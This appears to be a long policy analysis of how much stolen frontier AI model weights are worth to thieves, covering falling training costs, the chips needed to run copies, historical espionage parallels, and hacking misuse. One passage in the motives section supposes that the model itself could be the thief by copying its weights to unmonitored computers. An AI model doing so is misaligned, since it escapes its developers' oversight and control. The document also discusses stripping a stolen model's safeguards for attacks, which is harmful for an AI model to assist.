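Most recent estimates for training are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the statistical method behind Epoch's index and estimated about sixfold a year, with results ranging from twofold to fiftyfold across model families. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

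*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each level on an Artificial Analysis index, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute required fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

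The table shows what these rates would mean for a $1 billion model if hardware also improved by 1.3 times a year.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Half-life of replacement cost | Cost of matching the model after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.1 months | $256 million |
| 6-fold | 4.0 months | $128 million |
| 10-fold | 3.2 months | $77 million |
| 20-fold | 2.6 months | $38 million |
| 60-fold | 1.9 months | $13 million |

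Scher's method is noisy, giving a fall of 30,000-fold a year at one level on the index and twofold at another. A critic in the comments argued that this spread makes the method unreliable, and that later models look more efficient than they are because developers train them more heavily for the benchmarks. But the same critic forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the following year, which is not far from Scher's estimate.

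Scher also measures catch-up, meaning how cheaply a follower can repeat what a leader has already done, and replacement cost depends on this. Many studies of algorithmic progress instead try to measure how far improved methods push the frontier forward, which may well happen more slowly. A follower knows that the capability is possible, often has some idea how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

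### Doubts about a single rate

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that costs do not fall at the same rate for everyone. The historical estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding improvements that other researchers had measured.

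Most of the rest seems to come from changes that save more compute in larger training runs. The biggest was the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its predecessor needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. A laboratory with a huge budget therefore gained far more from the transformer than a small group did. Gundlach and colleagues experimented only on tiny models, with at most 29 million weights, and had to extrapolate very far to the size of real ones. Their experiments also left out most improvements in data.

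Evidence from finished models suggests that followers save a lot of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score on a test of general knowledge fell 50-fold, or roughly six- or sevenfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

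Better data probably explains much of the difference between these results, and distillation is the clearest example. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, which had to exist before it could be distilled. The half-life of a stolen model therefore depends on whether outsiders can query it. Three to six months seems a reasonable range once the victim has released the model. Before release, outsiders can't distil it, so the historical half-life of about six months is a safer assumption.

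Replacement cost also depends on who builds the replacement. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of the same compute as a typical small developer. In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that Ho and colleagues score slightly above the original GPT-4. Meta also passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index that month, but with a 405-billion-weight model.

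### The cost of running an old model

A stolen copy can also become an expensive way to get a given result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability falls about threefold a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has the newest estimate, about 2.5-fold with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, which gives half the weight to data on running costs and half to three studies of training. Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

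The thief's copy misses much of this improvement because its weights are fixed. If efficiency triples each year, a new model as capable as a year-old copy would need only a third of the computing power to run. A thief short of chips might therefore replace the copy as soon as it had an equally capable new model. The thief could also distil the copy into a smaller model, which would be slightly less capable but need less computing power.

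### When rivals overtake the model

Falling rank requires no change in what anything costs. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model a market in which the value of an AI model depends on how it compares with its rivals. Each company's share of customers is proportional to

K^θ × e^(−p)

where K is the capability of its model, p is its price and θ measures how much customers care about capability. Zhang and Zhang set θ at 2.5. If two companies charge the same price and one model is 10% more capable, it wins about 27% more customers. If its capability is double, it wins nearly six times as many. A rival's improvement therefore takes customers from a model that works exactly as well as before.

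They then write the yearly rate at which a model loses value as

δ = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂G

The first term, δ₀, is ordinary wear on servers and the cost of maintaining code. The second is the growth rate of the technological frontier, g, multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, δ₁. The third applies only to models behind the leader. In it, G is the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the model's own, and δ₂ is the penalty for being behind.

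In the simulation, a leader that stops innovating loses 23% of its model's value a year (0.08 + 1.5 × 0.10). The rate rises above 40% for companies that have fallen behind. With δ₂ at 0.6, a model loses 40% of its value a year when the leader's model is about a third more capable.

These figures are much less solid than the reasoning behind them. Zhang and Zhang chose δ₂ to match how quickly older models such as GPT-3 lost market share, and they say they based θ on how readily customers switch between models. They assume four competing companies and a frontier that grows by 10% a year, which they attribute to better chips and algorithms. Chips and algorithms have both improved much faster than that, though efficiency and capability aren't the same thing. If the frontier grew by 30% a year, the same equation would give a loss of 53%.

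The 23% figure also conflicts with the paper's own theory. Zhang and Zhang derive a formula that gives a δ₁ of about 2.8, but the 23% calculation uses 1.5. With 2.8, the loss would be 36% a year. The simulated market share doesn't match the 23% figure either. It drops from 25% to almost nothing in three years, while a loss of 23% a year would leave about half of it. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for any particular rate.

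If a model lost 23% of its value a year, its value would halve in about three years, far longer than leading models have kept their advantage over downloadable ones. The equation describes a company that sells access to its model, and some of it doesn't apply to a thief, because a copied file doesn't wear out and a spy agency has no market share to lose. But the agency still cares about relative capability if its targets defend themselves with better models.

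### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues explain why cheaper training doesn't necessarily let followers catch up. An improvement in efficiency has both an access effect, where more people can afford a given capability, and a performance effect, where the same money buys a better model.

Suppose that a new capability costs $1 billion to train and that the cost falls fourfold a year. A company with $62.5 million to spend can afford it after two years, and a small group with $1 million can afford it after five. But after two years, the original developer can spend $1 billion to train a model that would have cost $16 billion at the start. The largest investors therefore reach each new capability first, even as older ones spread.

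Leading developers also spend more every year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If its training budgets grew at that rate while efficiency also improved fourfold a year, each year's training run would use 16 times as much effective compute as the previous year's.

Mertens and colleagues found evidence of both effects. As the compute needed for a low score fell, the compute used for the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. That share may be too high, because their top model for early 2025 is GPT-4.5, which used an unusually large amount of compute and ranks below OpenAI's earlier o1 on Ho and colleagues' broader measure. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without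 much growth in training compute.

The leaders' advantage can shrink on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending gained their developers almost nothing while everyone else caught up. But in direct contests, such as financial trading, being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a great deal. Espionage and hacking are often such contests, so a stolen model could lose much of its value there when an opponent gets a slightly better one.

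Theft lets a country gain a capability without the usual investment, and Pilz and colleagues list it as one way that models spread. But it doesn't give the thief the victim's budget, so a victim that spends more can still reach the next capability first.

### Cheap to match, or outranked and still expensive

xAI's Grok 4 became much cheaper for a leading rival to match while it still ranked near the top. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after it, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. At a steady rate of fourfold a year, a saving that large would have taken 14 months. Epoch AI doubts that the saving was all genuine progress in that month, and OpenAI had methods that other developers lacked. Among the notable models that Ho and colleagues list, only GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4, which tied with o3, so a thief with Grok 4 would still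 have had one of the best models in the world.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the reverse. By mid-September 2026 it had dropped to third among the models compared in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, with a score of 162 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what Sol cost to train, but it was only a few months old. If the cost of matching it was falling fourfold a year, three months would have reduced that cost by only about 30%. Even at 26-fold a year, which combines Scher's 20-fold guess with better hardware, matching Sol after three months would still have cost 44% as much as training it did.

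The victim's spending on a model is a poor guide to either kind of value. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was much more capable. A spy who stole GPT-4.5 because it was expensive would have got a model that Ho and colleagues score below o1-mini, a small model OpenAI had released five months earlier.

### Who should care about which

For a company selling access to a model, rank matters most, because customers can switch to a better one. Replacement cost also matters, since cheaper training lets new competitors undercut its prices. A criminal would find stolen weights harder to sell once a free model matched their ability, because most buyers would no longer have a reason to pay. The weights might still have some value. Sloan (2025), in *What's an old AI model worth?*, guesses that the weights of Anthropic's retired Claude 3 Sonnet would sell for between $100,000 and $100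 million, partly because some people prefer a particular model's style.

A state competing with other states should also care mainly about rank, specifically how its best model compares with its opponents' and with what it could have built itself. Replacement cost determines how much money it saves by stealing a model. If it steals a $1 billion model that it would otherwise have matched six months later for $500 million, it saves $500 million. For a rich country, that is small compared with the value of having the capability six months early.

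The speed at which replacement cost falls also affects how long a competitor with less computing power takes to catch up. If a country's laboratories can spend only a quarter of what the victim spent, they have to wait for the cost to fall fourfold. That takes a year if the cost falls fourfold annually, but only six and a half months at the 13-fold annual rate that Epoch AI's best guess implies once hardware is included. The shorter wait is closer to the lag that Epoch AI and others have measured for China. This is only suggestive, because the one-quarter figure is illustrative and Chinese companies may have distilled American models.

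For a small group that wants one particular capability, such as help with a cyberattack, replacement cost matters but rank hardly does. As that cost falls, such groups will eventually be able to train a good enough model themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if efficiency keeps improving, dangerous models could be trained on small computing clusters that nobody monitors. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this could take longer than the headline rates of efficiency improvement imply, because small training runs benefit less from some of the best improvements.

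A group with $1 million would need five years to match a $1 billion model by itself. Most small groups won't have to wait that long, because someone richer will probably match the model first and publish the weights. Downloadable models have recently overtaken record-setting ones within four to nine months.

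## What the thief needs in order to use the model in time

A thief that gains six months from a stolen model has to spend some of that time getting it to run. After that, the model's value to the thief depends on how many chips the thief can spare and whether it has people who can use the answers.

### From file to working model

A weight file holds its numbers in large blocks, and the thief needs a program that combines the blocks in the right order. As RAND suggested, an engineer might infer some of that order from the file itself. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor estimates that reconstructing the rest would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the victim built into the model. Engineers had to work fairly hard to get the open model Gemma running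 properly, even though they had a paper describing it and a program that nearly worked.

If the job took 100 person-months, twenty engineers would need at least five months, so a theft that gained the thief six months would leave at most one to use the model. But contributors to the discussion thought that anyone able to steal the weights could probably take part of the code, which would make the architecture much easier to work out. With that code, a laboratory that already runs its own large models would probably need about a month. It could take longer if the victim wrote the code for chips the thief hasn't used. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which both design their own chips, while Chinese companies have bought theirs from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

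### Ord's argument that theft saves less and less

Once the model is running, the thief pays for the computing behind every answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could make weights less worth stealing. At the time, developers seemed to be gaining less from larger pretraining runs and more from letting models reason at length before answering. If that continued, a thief would save only the cost of training a model about the size of GPT-4, and that cost was falling roughly fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for the long reasoning that made the model good.

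Ord approximates the computing power a model uses over its life with a formula that amounts to

ND + P + qNI

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, P is the computing power for later training, q is the number of questions the model answers and I is the number of tokens it generates for each. A theft saves the first two terms. If P is small, the share of the total it saves is

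D / (D + qI)

For a model like GPT-4, Ord suggests a D of 10 trillion training tokens and an I of 1,000 tokens per answer. After 10 billion questions, the model has generated as many tokens as its training data contained, and the theft has saved half the total computing power needed for training and inference. If the answers are 100 times longer, the saving after the same number of questions falls to 1%. The formula leaves out constants, and a token takes about three times as much computing power in training as in inference, so the real saving would be closer to 3%.

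This assumes that the thief uses the model about as heavily as a leading company does. A spy agency might instead ask ten million hard questions that each get one of the longer answers, which comes to a trillion tokens. In that case, by the simple formula, the theft saves 91% of the total.

Current spending gives Ord some support. Epoch AI put Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, so even a $1 billion training run would be about a tenth of that. But the bill also covers experiments and failed training runs, which the thief avoids too, so the total doesn't show how much was spent on answering questions.

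Ord also considers what happens if developers use the extra inference during training. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the improved answers directly, and repeat. The weights then hold the results of that reasoning, which would make them more valuable to steal. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, far above the best humans, when it searched ahead before each move. Without any search, it still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so a thief with the finished network could have had a player that strong with almost no computing power.

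When the thief is a rich state, Ord's argument is most useful for showing how computing power limits the amount of work the thief can do with the model. If each answer needs 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can produce only a hundredth as many answers.

### How many copies China could run

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. The world total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Chinese companies therefore owned roughly 750,000. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which also uses Epoch AI's data, puts China's share at about 11%, but it measures electrical power. Older and less efficient chips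 use more electricity for the same work, which probably explains much of the difference.

China can't quickly make up the shortfall at home. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies might rent chips abroad, but running stolen weights on someone else's machines would risk discovery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that top laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so China's disadvantage against a single victim is smaller than the national shares suggest. A government that gathered chips from many companies could run one stolen model on a large number of them.

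The number of copies those chips could run is roughly

copies = chips × F × u / (2N × s)

where F is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, u is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, N is the number of weights and s is the number of tokens each copy generates per second. The 2 is there because each weight takes part in about two calculations per token.

Suppose the stolen model has a trillion weights, Ord's rough figure for GPT-4's class, and each copy generates 50 tokens a second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a cautious guess is that it achieves 10% of that when generating text. The formula then gives one copy per chip. The weights don't fit on a single chip, so in practice a group of 16 chips would hold them and run 16 copies at once.

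One copy running all day generates 4.3 million tokens. How much work that represents depends on how many tokens the model needs to do what a skilled person does in a day. The table shows how many people's work the copies could match under three assumptions about that number.

| Chips | 1 million tokens per day's work | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43,000 people | 4,300 | 430 |
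| 100,000 | 430,000 people | 43,000 | 4,300 |
| 750,000 | 3.2 million people | 320,000 | 32,000 |

These figures are rough. They ignore the computing power the model needs to read documents and code, which can be a large part of an AI agent's work. But many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which could make the figures several times higher. The bottom row is a limit that China wouldn't reach, because its companies need chips to serve customers and train their own models.

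About 100,000 chips, or 13% of China's stock, would be plenty for espionage or hacking, but might be too few to replace a large part of the country's white-collar work. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, running them for five months would cost about $730 million. If the stolen model had cost $1 billion to train, the theft would save 58% of the combined cost of training and use. If all 750,000 chips ran for the same five months, it would save 15%.

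### People who can use the answers

The thief also needs people to check and act on what the model produces. If one engineer could check the work of ten copies, a project running 43,000 copies would need 4,300 engineers, and finding that many with security clearance could take longer than setting up the chips. The project would need fewer engineers for work that a computer can check, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

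How soon a thief can use the model's answers also varies. A hacking unit can exploit a software flaw on the day the model finds it, but a weapons laboratory might need years to build and test a new design. Although the model would be long out of date by then, the design would still be useful, so a thief can use even a short period with a current model to produce things that stay useful for longer.

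Secrecy makes all of this harder. A government that wanted to hide the theft couldn't give the model to thousands of companies, and it might not tell even its own researchers where the answers came from. The most valuable uses are therefore likely to be those a small, trusted organisation can carry out alone.

### Which motives survive a gap of a few months

Banerjee finds several of the possible reasons for stealing weights weak. Selling access to a stolen model over the internet would be unlikely to make money, because a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the model was unreleased, the victim could release it and win the customers back. Selling the weights to another government is hardly more promising, as noted earlier.

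An activist might steal a model to publish it, which would give everyone the capability a few months early. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because the company it stole from could prove the theft. For example, the company could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the published copy. The same test could expose a state that sold access.

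Stealing weights to learn the victim's methods is also mostly a poor plan, though the thief might be able to get trade secrets by questioning the model if the company had trained it on its own internal documents. A reader who commented on the list doubted that current models' training data contains such secrets. A careful company could also leave those documents out.

Three motives for theft weaken less as newer models appear. Misuse doesn't require the best model, and an unreleased model could still speed up a thief's AI research. The thief might also be the model itself, if its goals differed from those its developer intended and it copied its weights to unmonitored computers. Newer models would do little to weaken that motive.

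Banerjee's list leaves out using the stolen model to train the thief's own models. For a country with strong laboratories, this may be the best reason to steal a model, because the benefit can continue after another model matches the stolen one.

### Training a successor from the stolen model

A thief can continue training the stolen weights, perhaps to improve the model's Chinese, teach it from military documents or give it more practice at finding software flaws. This avoids the cost of pretraining, but it ties the thief to the victim's architecture and to a model whose basic abilities will soon be a generation old. The model might also still respond to the victim's secret phrase without the thief knowing.

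Distillation is more flexible, because the thief can train a model of any design on the stolen model's outputs. Ord describes how a developer could use a reasoning model to make training data, and a thief could follow the same steps. The thief would ask the model for many proofs and programs, check them by computer and keep the best. For essays and other work without a clear right answer, the model could write several drafts and grade them. It could also filter the worst documents out of the thief's existing training data.

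The 100,000 chips in the example would generate 5 million tokens a second. They could produce 100 billion tokens of worked answers, enough for a lot of post-training, in under six hours. Replacing a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens would take 23 days, or almost eight months if the thief kept only one token in ten, which is longer than a typical window of use. A thief in a hurry would therefore do best to use the model to generate post-training data.

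Suppose the thief copies a model on 1 January that it would otherwise have matched on 1 July, and uses the model's outputs to finish an equivalent on 1 May. If development then continues at its usual pace, each later model also arrives two months early. The thief keeps this two-month gain, whereas the six-month gain from the stolen model alone would have shrunk to zero by 1 July.

The gain from a theft would last less well if the next model depended on something the theft didn't supply, such as more chips. A model trained on the stolen model's answers also tends to fall short of it unless the thief can check or improve those answers. Ord thinks that repeated rounds of reasoning and distillation might take language models far beyond their starting point, as they did AlphaGo Zero, but warns that the process could stall early or need years of engineering. If China's laboratories can distil the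 released model anyway, the stolen copy adds only better data and an earlier start. A theft therefore probably speeds up the thief's next model by some fraction of the months gained, but there is much less reason to expect it to speed up every later model by more and more.

### Stolen insights last longer

The methods used to build a model can be worth more than the model. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a thief can use stolen weights immediately, without further research. It can't run a stolen algorithmic insight, but it can apply the insight to successive generations of models.

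Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of a training method worth stealing. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A spy who had learned the method before its inventors published it would not have obtained a usable model, but the spy's country could have used the method to make every later language model it trained much more useful.

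If algorithms improve threefold a year, a thief that stole a year's worth of insights it didn't already have could train its next model with a third of the computing power. This would especially help a country short of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite China's DeepSeek as evidence that better methods can make up for less hardware. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks using about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of distillation. DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

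Insights also lose value once the thief's researchers would have found them anyway or a better method replaces them. Some stay valuable for only weeks, others for years. A thief without the chips, data or engineers to train a model, like Russia in *AI 2027*, would gain little from the insights. A thief that stole both insights and weights could use the working model to check its understanding of the methods.

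### What spying gained the Soviet bomb

Stealing American atomic bomb secrets probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet project by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved months or even years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995), and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for the atomic spies combined.

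None of these figures is firm. In *Why spy?* (2015), Wellerstein considers the saving hard to quantify because Soviet scientists repeated all the work independently. They didn't fully trust the stolen information, and most of them didn't know it existed. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, couldn't reveal where his information came from, and many colleagues thought he had excellent intuition.

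The Soviet government was also slow to use the intelligence it had. A British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, when the German army was approaching the city. The police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trick, and Kurchatov didn't see the report until about a year later. A state that stole an AI model would have less reason to doubt it, because its engineers could run the model and see what it did.

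Even with the bomb's design, the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium or enriched uranium, which was most of the work, and it began with very little uranium. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the known supply, and counts the shortage and the Soviet Union's ruined industry among the main causes of delay. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them finding or mining uranium. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany at the end of the war. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the first reactor, which matches the lower estimate of the time saved by Fuchs's spying.

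A thief can copy a model's weights in full, but how much it gains from the copy depends on its access to chips, and its rivals largely control the supply.

### A copied bomber and a spying economy

Soviet engineers took years to copy the American B-29 bomber, even though they had a complete example to work from. Several B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Union in 1944, and Stalin ordered an exact copy in June 1945. *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) describes how the designer Andrei Tupolev's team took one apart, measured and weighed each of its thousands of pieces, and had hundreds of factories learn to make them. Soviet mills couldn't produce aluminium sheet in American thicknesses, so engineers had to recalculate the strength of each aluminium part. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and the Soviet air force had more than 270 in service by 1950.

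By then, jet fighters were making such bombers vulnerable. The Soviet Union's own MiG-15 entered service in 1949, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis*. It ended daytime B-29 raids in the Korean War, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West*. The Tu-4 was still useful, and in 1951 one made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb. But Air & Space Forces Magazine considers its effect on industry more important, because copying the B-29 brought Soviet aircraft makers and their suppliers up to date. The bomber was soon outdated, but its builders used what they had learned on later aircraft.

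East Germany offers better evidence on lasting gains because its spies left records that economists could analyse. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) examines the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. It estimates that without this information, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 35%, for example, would have been about 30%.

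In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe the data as 189,725 items, each with a date, a source and keywords. They used the keywords to match items to industries, then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries that had received more stolen information. They controlled for each industry's own research and initial gap. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale.

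Spies might have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson ran one test using only informants who were already active at the start and another using cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects. They also found no effect on the gaps between West Germany and other developed countries, which makes a coincidence less likely.

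East Germany's gains from espionage came mainly from a small number of high-quality items and were largest in industries already close to the West German level. If the same holds for AI, China's leading laboratories would benefit more from a theft than weaker ones elsewhere. But espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research. A laboratory that came to rely on stolen models could struggle once the victim improved its security.

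### Why a model is easier to copy than a fighter jet

Copying weapons seems to have become harder since the Tu-4. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) note that Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, while China was struggling to match American fighter jets. They argue that this is because weapons have become enormously more complex. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, so engineers learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli cite the former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors, who wrote that knowledge that can't be written down is very hard to steal.

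The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth aircraft, was ahead of every other country. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the United States was still unrivalled in stealth. Both can be true, since a country can fail to catch the leader and still gain a lot over everyone else.

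Complexity is much less of an obstacle to stealing weights. A frontier model is extremely complex, but a copy of the file is identical to the original, and the thief doesn't have to manufacture anything or understand how the model works. A well-equipped laboratory could have the model running in about a month, while it took nearly two years to get the first Tu-4 into the air. Further copies cost almost nothing, so the number the thief can run depends mainly on how many chips it has.

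Tacit knowledge matters again when the thief tries to train the next model. Tupolev's engineers had to learn how to make every part of the B-29, and that knowledge remained useful after the bomber became obsolete. Engineers who only run a stolen model learn far less about how to build one.

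## Dangerous uses that do not depend on having the best model

A thief that wants to break into computers needs a model that can get into the systems it has chosen, and may not care if it learns little about how to build the next model. A copy that could break into those systems in April can still do so in October, whatever other developers have released since. This was why Nevo worried more about misuse than about competition.

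### A fixed level of ability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes between a frontier target, which is the best model of the day, whatever it can do, and a fixed-capability target, which is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, in any model that has it. A government might try to control either one. Toner puts hacking critical infrastructure and making biological weapons in the second category, and both abilities get cheaper to acquire every year.

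Some harmful uses may not need a frontier model. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that the models of the time could already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon. If so, a thief with that aim gains only the extra help that the stolen model gives over a free one. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, similarly argues that most criminal groups aren't held back by any single hard task, so a fairly good model that they can run privately and use for many tasks may help them more than a much better one they can't get.

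A stolen model can even become more capable after the theft. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got further in simulated attacks the more tokens it could use, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. AISI writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it expects more gains beyond that limit. A thief with plenty of chips could therefore get more out of the same weights. Toner also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

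Defences can make a stolen copy less dangerous over time. Once a software company fixes a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can no longer use the copy to exploit it. Screening orders for dangerous materials and detecting outbreaks early similarly reduce the danger from biological weapons. The victim's next model can help defenders find flaws that the older copy would also have found. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, but someone still has to do the defensive work.

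Once anyone can download an equally good model, other attackers will exploit some of the same flaws the thief could have used until they are patched, and defenders will start looking for them. This matters to a thief that wants to be the only one with the capability, such as a spy agency hoping to surprise its targets, but hardly at all to a terrorist group.

### How far downloadable models trail in hacking

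In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest to an expert. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated computer network that the model had to work through step by step. There GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

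AISI gives less weight to the longer gap because it has few simulated networks, and because a model can get stuck in one through poor planning as well as poor hacking. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December, so it trailed by four months in hacking and six months overall.

Barry's October estimate of six to seven months uses a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index and the newer GLM-5.3. A difference of a month or two between the estimates isn't surprising, given how much measured gaps in general capability vary with the tests used.

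A thief in April could not have used any of these figures to predict how long a stolen Mythos Preview would stay ahead. AISI described that month's gains by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as among the largest it had seen, and cautioned that its estimate didn't predict whether downloadable models would repeat them. GPT-4 had also been a big jump, and it went unmatched for 16 months. In June, however, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the gap at perhaps five to seven months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026), which reported his estimate, also warned that downloadable models could soon have similar abilities.

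### A copy of Mythos Preview stolen in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It was the first model to complete AISI's test attack on a small simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

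The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company once it had a way in. It does not show how the model would perform against a well-defended company.

Suppose a thief copied the model on the day of the announcement and needed a month to get it running. By AISI's range, an equally capable downloadable model would appear between 7 August and 7 November, giving the thief three to six months of use before then. By Epoch AI's range, it would appear between 7 October and 7 November, giving the thief five to six months.

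During that time, other people could use a model with similar abilities but could not download it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Sceptics took its similar scores as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Even if they were right, anyone who wanted to use GPT-5.5 for attacks had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, while a thief running its own copy of Mythos Preview could have removed Anthropic's.

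Kimi K3 was the first downloadable model to complete the same network. Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July, less than four months after the imagined theft. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish its success rate from that of Mythos Preview, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in about 15% of ten-attempt tests.

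However, K3 was clearly behind on other measures. It completed 17 steps on average, barely more than Opus 4.6. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average.

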